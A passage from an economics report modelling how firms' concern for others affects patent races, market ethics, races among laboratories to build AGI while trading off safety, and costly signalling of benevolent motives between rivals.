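|---|---|---|---|
| Two private firms | 8.2% | 8.2% | 6.1 years |
| Public A, private B; discovery worth 100 million to society | 6.3% | 8.0% | 7.0 years |
| Public A, private B; discovery worth 200 million to society | 10.1% | 8.3% | 5.5 years |

In the second row, A's slower pace makes the race less urgent for B, which slows down slightly too. Expected welfare rises from 36.7 million to 37.5 million. In the third row, the public firm is the same, but the discovery is worth twice as much to society as to the winner, so the public firm invests more than a private firm would. B speeds up in response. A benevolent competitor therefore slows the race if duplication is the main problem, but speeds it up if customers receive enough of the benefit.

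### "If we don't, someone else will"

According to the replacement argument, restraint is pointless because somebody else will do the harmful thing anyway. Arms dealers and farmers who keep animals in cages use this argument. It is strongest when a rival would replace every sale that a company refused to make, as in the case described earlier. It is weaker in the contest and the Cournot market, where B replaces only part of what A gives up.

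Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, study a company that stays in business and chooses how ethically to make its product. The company maximises profit plus α times social welfare. They find that, under certain conditions, stronger competition does not affect its ethical choice.

Suppose a safety measure costs 3 per unit sold and prevents 10 of harm to outsiders. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a company adopts the measure if its α is above 0.3, whether it has one competitor or twenty. This is because two effects cancel out exactly. Competition makes it easier to lose customers by being ethical, but it also reduces the profit lost with each one.

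This result requires that the company be free to adjust its price, and that both the cost of ethical conduct and the company's concern about the harm grow in proportion to sales. It then holds whether the company cares about all the harm in its industry or only the harm from its own products. It also holds when companies choose quantities and rivals don't expand in response to a company's ethical choice, so it doesn't depend on replacement.

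If a regulator or a platform fixes the price, competition can erode ethics. Suppose a doctor earns a fixed 10 per patient and has 100 patients, some of whom want a harmful prescription. Refusing to overprescribe prevents an average of 5 of harm for each patient who stays. With an α of 0.4, the doctor values that at 2 per patient. If 5 patients leave for a more obliging doctor, the doctor loses 50 in income but values the prevented harm at 190, and so refuses. If competition is stronger and 30 leave, the doctor loses 300 and values the prevented harm at only 140, and so overprescribes. But Dewatripont and Tirole find that stronger competition at a fixed price improves conduct when customers prefer ethical suppliers.

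A company also can't keep lowering its price if doing so would bankrupt it. When customers prefer the less ethical product, intense competition forces nonprofits and very ethical companies to behave almost like the least ethical profit-seeking firm in the market. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, this happens even if only one such firm enters a market that previously contained only nonprofits. The owners' high α then makes almost no difference, unless donors or investors will cover the losses. Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, argue that competition can drive highly ethical suppliers out altogether, and that markets produce too little ethical conduct even when such suppliers are present.

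The result is hard to apply to research races because it requires costs to grow with sales. A laboratory that tests a new technology before releasing it may pay much the same for the test whether it has a thousand customers or a million. Suppose a test costs 3,000 in total and prevents 10 of harm per unit sold. A company with an α of 0.5 runs the test only if it expects to sell more than 600 units. If new competitors reduce its expected sales from 1,000 to 500, it drops the test, although its α hasn't changed.

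Benevolence can also make a company compete harder. If A's product causes harm of 2 per unit and B's causes 10, every customer who switches from B to A prevents harm of 8. With α at 0.5, A values this at 4 and sets its price as if its costs were 4 lower. The replacement argument now favors competing, because A's restraint would send customers to a more harmful supplier. The same reasoning becomes more dangerous when the race itself can cause a disaster for everyone.

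If a company cares about its own conduct regardless of the consequences, its behaviour can depend on how much it sells. Suppose its owners would give up as much as 3,000 to avoid using child labour, however much they produce, and avoiding it costs 3 per unit. They will avoid it only if they sell fewer than 1,000 units. Dewatripont and Tirole conclude that competition weakens this kind of ethics when it increases each firm's sales, but strengthens it when new firms divide the same market into smaller shares. Owners who follow Kant's categorical imperative, and choose as if every competitor would copy them, behave ethically however strong the competition is. The replacement argument doesn't apply to them because it depends on competitors choosing differently.

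## Races in which one actor's speed endangers everyone

A company that overspends in an ordinary contest wastes its own money, but in some races it can also endanger other people. If it skips tests to release a powerful technology first and the technology fails badly, its rivals and the public may suffer as much as it does. Most formal models of this problem concern AI, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most or all human cognitive work. Their results differ on whether caring about others would slow such a race. None of the models includes α, so every result below that involves α is this report's extension.

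### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, it doesn't mind who wins. Partial benevolence lowers enmity. If the winner gets 1 and the losers get nothing, a team with weight α values a rival's success at α, so e = 1 − α. A team could also have low enmity for selfish reasons, such as expecting a share of the winner's profits.

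Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains εse/μ. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, its AI is more likely to cause a disaster, and this costs it ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = μ / (en) = μ / ((1 − α)n)

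up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1, the probability of disaster is:

| α of every team | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 20% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but cutting corners still improves its odds of winning by the same amount.

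Benevolence helps less if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. For two teams with an α of 0.5, the probability of disaster is then 56% instead of 0. Even as α approaches 1, the probability falls only to a third. A team that became more careful might lose to a weaker team that was already less careful, so concern for others gives it a reason to stay ahead as well as to be careful.

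Concern for outsiders also makes teams more careful. Suppose a disaster causes outsiders a loss of 1, and each team gives that loss a weight of 0.5. Two teams that don't care about each other, and don't know their own or each other's capability, then raise their safety from 0.5 to 0.75. They do so because each controls how dangerous its own AI would be.

### When the danger cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a preemption race, in which each side acts early because it fears that the other will act first. Two actors are each able to deploy AGI, and the question is whether to lead or follow. A working AGI is worth V, and deploying it costs I. It works safely with probability π. Otherwise there is a disaster, in which each actor loses D. The follower gets a share S of the value if the AGI works. The expected payoffs are

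leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it cancels out when an actor compares them. Leading is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

D doesn't appear in this threshold, so an actor deploys at the same point however terrible the disaster would be.

Suppose S = 0, I = 10, π = 0.5 and D = 100. The threshold for V is 10/0.5 = 20, but V must exceed (10 + 50)/0.5 = 120 for the leader to do better by deploying than if no one deployed. When V is between 20 and 120, each actor deploys even though it expects a loss. At V = 50, for example, the leader expects −35 and the follower −50, while both would get 0 if neither deployed.

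Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If D doubles to 200, the upper threshold rises to 220 and the lower one stays at 20, so a worse disaster makes the region wider. (The width is the upper threshold minus the lower one; his Proposition 3 mistakenly reverses the subtraction.) He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. In that case D affects only the side that strikes, and with the same numbers the threshold for striking would be 120.

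If A is partly benevolent towards B, it values leading at the leader's payoff plus α times the follower's. It values following at the follower's payoff plus α times the leader's. The difference is

(1 − α) × (leader's payoff − follower's payoff)

For any α below 1, this is positive at the same values of V as before, so the threshold is still 20. Concern for outsiders also cancels out, because they face the same danger whoever deploys. Benevolence does change what A thinks of the result. With an α of 0.5 towards B, A would prefer that nobody deploy unless V is above 170, but it still deploys whenever V is above 20.

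Sharing the prize raises the threshold, whereas caring about the rival does not. If the follower gets 40% of the value, the threshold rises from 20 to 100, because the leader gives up part of the prize but still bears the whole cost. If A cares about B, it also gives weight to the cost B would bear by leading, so the prize and the cost shrink by the same proportion. Tan recommends agreements to share the prize and a financial penalty for unsafe deployment, but both would need enforcement.

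### The saviour premium

So far both actors' products have been equally safe. If A thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability π_self and B's with a lower probability π_rival, the danger no longer cancels out. With S = 0, the leader's payoff minus the follower's is

π_self × V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium, the extra reason to win that comes from believing one's own product is safer. If π_self is 0.5 and π_rival is 0.45, the premium is 100 × 0.05 = 5, and A's threshold falls from 20 to 10.

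D is A's own loss, so even a selfish actor has a saviour premium. Benevolence makes the premium larger because A also counts the harm a disaster would do to others. The table gives the value of V above which A deploys, assuming that outsiders would also lose 100 in a disaster.

| A's α | Rival equally safe | Rival less safe, A cares about the rival | Rival less safe, A cares about outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
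| 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4.9 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 5 |

With an α of 0.5 towards the rival, A would deploy an AGI worth nothing just to stop B from deploying a less safe one. If A believed B's AGI was safer than its own, the premium would be negative. With a π_rival of 0.55, a selfish A's threshold rises to 30, and an α of 0.5 towards outsiders raises it further, to 35.

The effect of benevolence therefore depends on whether an actor believes it is more careful than its rival, which it has an interest in believing. Two rivals can both believe this and speed up, although at most one of them is right.

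The same belief raises spending in the lottery contest, where each of two selfish rivals spends V/4 on a prize worth V. If each believes that the other's win would harm the public by L more than its own would, winning is worth V + αL to each, and each spends (V + αL)/4. With V and L both at 100 and an α of 0.5, each rival's spending rises from 25 to 37.5. If only A holds the belief, A spends 36 and B spends 24, so the total rises from 50 to 60.

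If the rivals give each other the same weight as the public, each spends

((1 − α)V + αL) / 4

Benevolence then reduces spending if L is smaller than V and increases it if L is larger. So a company that sees its rival as a serious danger to the public may invest more the more benevolent it is, even if it also wishes the rival well.

### When slowing down reduces the danger

Unlike Tan's actors, those in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) can make the world safer by waiting. The paper models three AI laboratories during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. A lab that uses a larger share reaches the end of the period sooner and has a better chance of winning a commercial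 prize. But safety knowledge builds up over time, so a faster lab reaches each level of capability knowing less about how to control its AI. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

The central quantity is a lab's hurdle, the smallest reduction in danger for which the lab will accept another month of delay. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, so a hurdle of 1% means a reduction of 0.01 in cumulative hazard. For comparison, a 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

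In his main example, arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75% to a lab, with 0.25% from getting its payoff sooner and 2.5% from better odds of the prize. Two thirds of the loss from any danger a lab adds falls on the other two labs. A selfish lab ignores that part, so it delays a month only if the total reduction in danger is at least three times the 2.75% it gives up, or about 8.3%.

If each lab counted all the danger it adds, the hurdle would fall to 2.75%. The share of computing power used for capability research would then fall from 50% to 3.1%, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 33%. A common rule that set the same share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff would lower the share to 0.06% and the probability to 6%.

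Labs that count all the danger in this way still want to take the prize from each other. If they instead give weight α to everything the other labs gain or lose, the prize matters less to them too. Their hurdle, in percent, is then

(0.75 + 7.5(1 − α)) / (1 + 2α)

Gan reports research shares and probabilities for several hurdles, so it is possible to work out which α would produce each.

| α of all three labs | Hurdle | Research share | Probability of catastrophe |
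|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.23 | 4.5% | 8% | 49% |
| 0.42 | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| 0.83 | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

In this model, an α of less than a quarter cuts the research share by more than four fifths. Concern for outsiders, whom Gan leaves out, would also reduce the share. If α times the public's loss in a catastrophe were twice a lab's own loss, the hurdle would again be 2.75%.

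These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not estimates. The 75% probability and the race's 18-month length come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose how strongly a head start affects the odds of winning the prize so that racing labs would spend exactly 50% of their computing power on research.

He also tries a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. The selfish hurdle is then 1.7%, and labs that count all the danger they add again choose a research share of 3.1%. By this report's calculation from his figures, that would lower the probability to about 8%. He finds that when the probability at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of competition makes 50% an equilibrium. He cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of only 5% to 10%, although the questions weren't about a race at full speed.

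The labs in the model also choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't react if a rival pulls ahead. Slowing down helps only because safety research continues in the meantime. If safety knowledge didn't grow, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, so concern for others would be a reason to hurry. Gan finds that even a common rule would not slow the labs down in that case.

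### How rivals respond to one cautious lab

If only one of Gan's three labs cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two lower theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, and this drop is 27% of the one a common rule would achieve. A single benevolent lab therefore reduces the danger even after its rivals respond.

But rivals don't always slow down when one lab does. When A slows down, B becomes more likely to win. This gives B a reason for caution, because it has more to lose in a catastrophe, but also a reason to hurry, because its odds become more sensitive to its own speed. If A slows down slightly, B does too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab keeps whether or not it wins, where N is the number of labs. With two labs this is always true. With three, the prize has to be more than 3 times as large, and with four, more than 8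 times. Gan's main example is on the boundary, so a small cut by one lab has no effect on the others, although a large one slows them.

More safety research can also make rivals bolder. When Gan raises every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the racing labs raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe still falls, but only to 54%.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more into speed, and AGI becomes more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to have negative value. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a firm that dropped out would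 suffer the catastrophe anyway. The same cancellation occurs in Tan's model.

The same summary reports that if one firm can credibly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too. Such a commitment usually needs enforcement, but a firm known to have a high α might not need it, because it would not want to break its promise. The paper also finds that a cautious public project can sometimes improve welfare. According to UChicago Harris, such a project would offer a safer route to AGI and make private competitors more careful, much as a welfare-maximising public firm can make a patent race less intense. Adding a benevolent competitor can therefore help, even though adding an ordinary one makes the race more dangerous.

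### Why the models disagree

Tan assumes that if actor A doesn't deploy, actor B will, so A's restraint only changes who deploys. In Gan's model, each lab adds its own danger, so a lab that slows down makes everyone safer whatever the others do.

There are many possibilities in between. Suppose that if A waits, B deploys with probability q, and otherwise nobody does. Tan's case is a q of 100%. With his payoffs and the numbers used above, and equally safe products, A deploys if V is above the following thresholds:

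| Chance that B deploys if A waits (q) | Selfish A | A with an α of 0.5 towards B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 30 | 47 |
| 50% | 70 | 120 |
| 0% | 120 | 170 |

Benevolence makes a difference unless B is certain to deploy. If there is even a 10% chance that B will also wait, an α of 0.5 raises the threshold by more than half.

This also limits the saviour argument. If A's AGI would be safe with probability 0.5 and B's with probability 0.45, the chance of disaster is 50% if A deploys and 0.55q if A waits, where q is the probability that B deploys if A waits. Public safety alone therefore justifies racing only if q is above about 91%. Below that, A increases the danger by deploying first, even if it is right that its AGI is safer.

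Tan accepts that the assumption can fail. If A can verify that B is far from being able to deploy, he expects A to weigh the danger again. He expects the opposite near the end of the race, when a trailing actor that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system.

### Conditions for mutual restraint

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries, each of which either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates. Being first is worth G more than being second. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country at the baseline pace has only a chance x of being first against an accelerating rival. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c from the added danger.

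If B stays at the baseline pace, A gains (0.5 − x)G by accelerating and loses c. If the gain is larger than the loss, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is larger, the game is what this report calls a stag hunt and Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are then both stable.

If G is 100 and x is 0.2, accelerating gains A 30. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is 20 and a stag hunt when c is 40. If both countries have weight α, the gain shrinks to 30(1 − α), because it comes at the other's expense, and the cost grows to (1 + α)c. When c is 20, any α above 0.2 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. When c is 40, an α of 0.5 lowers the belief threshold from 75% to 25%.

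However, if B is already accelerating, A faces the danger whatever it does. A then gains 30(1 − α) by accelerating and adds no danger, so mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium at any α below 1. This assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one, which the RAND report lists among the assumptions that future work could change. If a second racer reduced each country's payoff by a further 10, a country with an α above 0.5 would hold back even against an accelerating rival.

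Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly between restraint and acceleration until AGI arrives, earning returns from ordinary AI along the way. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, and if the countries earn more in the meantime when both hold back than when both accelerate. Each country must also be able to tell when the other has accelerated.

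*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can change their speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of safety research, rises at a steady rate slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

When risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, and the firms can't sustain a pace that stays at the safety threshold. When risk is intermediate, both racing and this safe pace are equilibria. When risk is high, the safe pace is still an equilibrium, but constant racing is not. So greater danger can restrain even selfish firms, whereas in Tan's model it doesn't change when they deploy. The leading firm can reduce the danger by slowing down, and its rival can see this and slow down too.

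Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to society. One of their examples, at an intermediate level of risk, suggests how little concern might be needed. The leader is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader races too, it gets 0.345 per unit of its initial profit. If it slows to the safe pace until the rival catches up and then races, it gets 0.340. Slowing down lowers the leader's payoff by about 1.5%, but it raises the rival's from 0.345 to 0.428 per unit of the rival's initial profit. An α of 0.09 towards the rival is enough to make the leader prefer slowing down.

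Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can develop a system internally before its rival finds out can build a lead that the rival can't easily undo. At intermediate levels of risk, the safe pace may survive only if the rival finds out soon enough. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. In their model, teams choose a safety level once, so they can use what they know to decide how much safety to give up but can't respond to what the others then do. AI developers make decisions repeatedly, so the case for openness is more relevant to them.

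### Which game fits AI competition

None of these models has been fitted to data on how AI developers respond to each other, so the choice between them depends on how realistic their assumptions are. Developers invest over many years and release one system after another, so a decision about next year's computing budget is closer to the choices in Gan's model, or Fudenberg and Koh's, than to Tan's single decision to deploy. When developers are making these investment decisions, slowing down can give safety research more time, rivals can respond, and benevolence can reduce investment.

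Tan's model fits better at the end of a race, when two developers are close together and each expects the other to deploy within weeks. Tan makes a similar distinction, saying that the RAND game describes the choice before a race has begun and that his own model describes a race already under way. But companies can foresee the end of a race, and if they expect to face the situation Tan models, they have a reason to build a lead now. A company that thinks it is the safest has more reason than the others.

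The number of competitors also matters. In the earlier example, there had to be at least a 91% chance that someone else would deploy for A's deployment to be safer for the public than waiting. If each rival is 50% likely to deploy, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 50% with one rival, 88% with three and 94% with four. To justify racing on these grounds, a developer with one serious rival would need to be almost sure that its rival would deploy, while a developer with four could be much less sure about each of them.

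Beliefs about the danger may matter even more. In both the RAND game and Fudenberg and Koh's, selfish competitors who think the risk is small have no stable way to hold back. An executive who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely may care a great deal about the public and still see little reason to slow down, because α only multiplies the harm the executive expects.

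## When motives cannot be verified

So far we have assumed that each company knows its rival's α. In practice a company can count a rival's engineers and estimate its budget, but it has to guess why the rival wants to win. Game theorists call an actor's private motives its type. Other actors can only assign probabilities to it.

### Three types of company

In the earlier stag hunt, racing always pays 3, mutual restraint pays 4 and holding back alone pays 0. The belief threshold was 0.75 for a selfish company and 0.5 for one with an α of 0.5. The game can also include a greedy type, which prefers to race whatever its rival does, perhaps because its owner values winning for its own sake.

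Suppose 30% of companies are benevolent, 40% are selfish and 30% are greedy. Every company knows these proportions, but none can tell which type a particular rival is. The greedy companies race, so the chance that a rival holds back is at most 70%. A selfish company holds back only if that chance is at least 75%, so the selfish companies race too. The benevolent companies can work this out, so they expect only other benevolent companies to hold back. That puts the chance at 30%, and they need 50%, so they also race. Every company therefore races, although the benevolent and selfish companies, 70% of the total, would have been better off if they had all held back against each other.

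| Benevolent | Selfish | Greedy | Types that can hold back in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 30% | none |
| 30% | 50% | 20% | benevolent and selfish |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | benevolent only |
| 0% | 70% | 30% | none |
| 0% | 80% | 20% | selfish |

If greedy companies fall to 20%, the chance of meeting a restrained rival can reach 80%, which is enough for both other types to hold back. If benevolent companies reach 50%, they can hold back on their own, even though every selfish company races. Everyone racing is also an equilibrium in every row, so the table shows only where restraint is possible.

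The last two rows contain no benevolent companies, yet their results match those of the first two. When 30% of companies are benevolent, restraint therefore depends on how many are greedy, and benevolence makes no difference. Benevolence changes the result only in the third row. Making the benevolent companies kinder would not help in the first row, because even with an α of 1 their threshold would be 37.5%, and only 30% of companies share their motives.

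### How a little greed can spread

In that example, restraint is impossible only when more than 25% of companies are greedy. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that a tiny number can be enough. It builds on a story by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which an armed householder meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

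In their model, two governments each decide whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that refrains while the other builds loses d. Building costs c, and brings a gain of μ if the other government does not build. The cost c differs between governments, and each knows only its own. It can include moral and political costs, so a more peaceful government has a higher c. Every government's c is below d, so each would build if it were sure that the other would. A government whose c is below μ is the greedy type, and builds whatever the other does.

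Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, d is 120 and μ is 1. Only 1% of governments are greedy, but a 1% chance of facing a builder makes building worthwhile for any government with a cost below 2.19 (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 120). So 2.19% of governments build, which raises the cutoff to 3.6, and then to 5.3. After 17 rounds of this reasoning, the cutoff has passed 100 and every government builds.

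The spread depends on what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. If F(c) is the share of governments with a cost of c or less, the condition is

F(c) × d ≥ c for every c

When this condition holds, an arms race is the only equilibrium, however small μ is. Evenly spread costs satisfy it. Suppose instead that 1% of governments have costs below 1 and the other 99% have costs between 50 and 100. The cutoff still rises to 2.19, but no more governments have costs that low, so the spread stops. The danger therefore comes from both the greedy governments who start the spread and the governments near the cutoff at each step. In the second case, both governments building is still an equilibrium, but both can now refrain unless one is greedy.

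Baliga and Sjöström's payoffs don't include α. With α added, a government also counts the loss it would cause by building against an unarmed rival, which is 120α here. Suppose a random 20% of governments have an α of 0.5 and the rest are selfish. The benevolent ones want to build only if they think the other government is at least 33% likely to build. Building then stops spreading when about a sixth of governments are building, all of them selfish. If only 10% are benevolent, it doesn't stop, and the benevolent governments end up building as well. Hidden benevolence can therefore prevent an arms race, but only if it is common enough.

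Baliga and Sjöström also find that the spread can't happen if one side's preferences are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. If everyone knows that a government's cost is at least 2.19, that government can safely refrain, because only 1% of opponents would build against it anyway.

Verifying one side's motives can also make restraint possible in the first population of companies, where 30% are greedy. If everyone knows that A has an α of 0.5, a selfish B can predict that A will hold back as long as A thinks B is at least 50% likely to do so. The 70% of rivals who are not greedy then have a reason to hold back, which justifies A's belief. Verifying that A is selfish rather than greedy would not be enough, because a selfish A would need to think B at least 75% likely to hold back. Benevolence changes the outcome here only because the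 rival knows about it.

### Why good intentions are easy to claim

The simplest way for A to reveal its motives is to announce them. Such an announcement is cheap talk if making it has no direct effect on A's payoff. Whether anyone should believe it depends on what A would gain by lying.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each government wants the other to be unarmed, even if it has already decided to arm itself. Governments that plan to arm and those that don't therefore both want to sound peaceful, and if they make the same statement, the other side learns nothing from it. AI companies' statements about their motives raise the same problem, because a company that intends to race usually also benefits from professing goodwill, since a rival that relaxes is easier to beat.

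A selfish company sometimes has no incentive to lie. In the stag hunt where racing yields 3 whatever the rival does, a selfish company that intends to race gains nothing from misleading its rival. But if racing alone yields even slightly more than racing against someone, the company has a reason to lie.

Baliga and Sjöström find a more surprising exception. Before deciding whether to build, each government can call itself a dove or a hawk. If the tougher half simply said "hawk" and the more peaceful half "dove", an arms race would still be certain. But there is an equilibrium in which the types divide differently:

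| Type | What it says | When it builds |
|---|---|---|
| Very tough (lowest costs) | Dove | always |
| Fairly tough | Hawk | unless both say hawk |
| Normal | Dove | only if the other says hawk |

The very tough governments pose as doves so that they can arm against a rival that doesn't. The fairly tough ones most want to avoid being caught unarmed, so they call themselves hawks, which ensures that both sides make the same choice. Two hawks both stay unarmed, because each has revealed that it isn't greedy, while a hawk and a dove both arm. The absence of fairly tough governments from the group that says "dove" breaks the chain of types that would otherwise have spread the arms race, so two normal governments can trust each other.

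If costs are spread from 0 to 100, d is 120 and μ is 1, solving their equations gives a population in which 15% of governments are very tough, 5% are fairly tough and 80% are normal. Both sides refrain in 63% of meetings, compared with none if they couldn't talk. In another 24%, a very tough government arms against a normal one that trusted it. If μ is only 0.01, both refrain in 95% of meetings.

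Baliga and Sjöström classify Hitler as an insincere dove because he signed a naval accord with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to keep. They classify British leaders in 1912, who hoped to avoid a battleship race with Germany, as sincere doves. Baliga and Sjöström's model also has an equilibrium in which everybody ignores messages, and another in which talking prevents an arms race only about half the time. Cheap talk can therefore help, but only if rivals understand the messages in the same way and greedy types are rare.

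### When a costly signal works

A costly signal is an act that a less benevolent actor would lose too much by copying. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd uses such signals to explain how states that distrust each other can come to cooperate, and discusses the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's policies at the end of the Cold War.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out a two-round version of Kydd's model with two types of state. A security seeker prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of the other side, as in a stag hunt. A greedy state prefers to take advantage, and it always does best in a single round by defecting. Kydd defines trust, t, as the probability that the other state is a security seeker.

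| Own choice | Other's choice | Security seeker's payoff | Greedy state's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −1 | −1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | 0 |

The states play twice, and the payoffs in the first round are k times those in the second. If k is very small, a greedy state cooperates in the first round to win the other's trust, then defects when more is at stake. If k is very large, even a security seeker may be too afraid to cooperate. For values of k in between, security seekers cooperate in the first round and greedy states don't, so each state's choice reveals its type.

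With these payoffs, a greedy state stops pretending to be a security seeker if k is at least 2t. When trust is below one half, a security seeker risks cooperating if k is at most 2t/(1 − 2t). At a trust of 1/3, the first round's stakes must therefore be between 67% and 200% of the second round's. At a trust of 0.1, the range is 20% to 25%. Some range always exists, and Kydd concludes that security seekers can reassure each other however little trust they begin with. But very distrustful states have to start small, and the range of stakes that works is narrow.

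Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them students, who played for money. Cooperating in the first round was a better sign of good intentions when more was at stake, as the model predicts. Security seekers made under 60% of the cooperative choices at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. But trust was harder to build than the model predicts. When each player had only a one in three chance of being a security seeker, pairs of security seekers failed to cooperate in the second round 60% to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

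Kydd's signal separates greedy types from everybody else, but it doesn't distinguish benevolent companies from selfish ones in a stag hunt, because both prefer mutual restraint. A signal of benevolence must be one that even a selfish, non-greedy company would refuse to send.

### Costly signals in an investment race

Suppose A could delay a product for a year, which would cost it 10 million and spare outsiders 12 million of harm. If the delay convinced B that A was benevolent, B would relax, which would be worth 6 million to A. If A were selfish, it would not spend 10 million to gain 6 million. With an α of 0.5, A also values the prevented harm at 6 million, so the delay is worth 12 million to it and is worthwhile. B can therefore infer from the delay that A is benevolent.

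The signal works only if its cost is in the right range:

| Cost of the delay to A | Selfish A | A with an α of 0.5 | What B learns from a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | delays | delays | nothing |
| 10 million | doesn't delay | delays | A is benevolent |
| 15 million | doesn't delay | doesn't delay | no delay occurs |

The range runs from 6 million to 12 million, and its upper end depends on α and on how much harm the delay prevents. An act separates the two types when it does something that only the benevolent type values. Burning 10 million in public would not separate them, because it would cost both types the same and neither would do it.

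Greedy rivals make this harder, because they may gain the most from being trusted. Suppose a greedy A would use B's trust to build a decisive lead worth 14 million. It would copy any signal costing less than that, and a benevolent A would pay no more than 12 million, so no delay could convince B. For a delay to work as a signal again, it would have to prevent more harm, or B would have to limit what it could lose by trusting A, as Kydd's states do when they start small.

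B must also be able to see the sacrifice, and A must not be able to undo it. Cancelling a data centre and selling the land costs A more than announcing a pause and continuing the research in private. A delay is weak evidence if A has other reasons for it, such as a product that doesn't work yet or a shortage of money. Publishing a valuable safety technique is more convincing in one respect, because A can't take it back. But A gives up little if the technique has no commercial use, and a selfish company might publish it to attract staff.

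Other people's reactions can sometimes turn a statement into a costly signal. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* models two leaders who each need to convince the other that they will cooperate. In this model, leaders who intend to cooperate can reveal it just by saying so, if competing market actors make sufficiently expensive changes in expectation of cooperation. Something similar could happen if a company announced a slower schedule and its investors and most ambitious engineers left because of it. The announcement itself would be free, but losing those people would hurt a company that planned to race.

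### A small chance of cooperation

A few greedy types can make everyone race, but in a long game a small chance of meeting a cooperative type can have the opposite effect. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) studies two players who repeat the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times. If both are certain that the other is selfish, they reason backward from the last round, as in Willis and colleagues' analysis, and defect in every round.

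Now suppose B thinks there is a small chance, δ, that A plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Even a selfish A then has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because defecting once would reveal that A is selfish, and both players would defect from then on. As long as A keeps imitating tit-for-tat, B also has a reason to cooperate, since B expects cooperation in return and would be punished for defecting.

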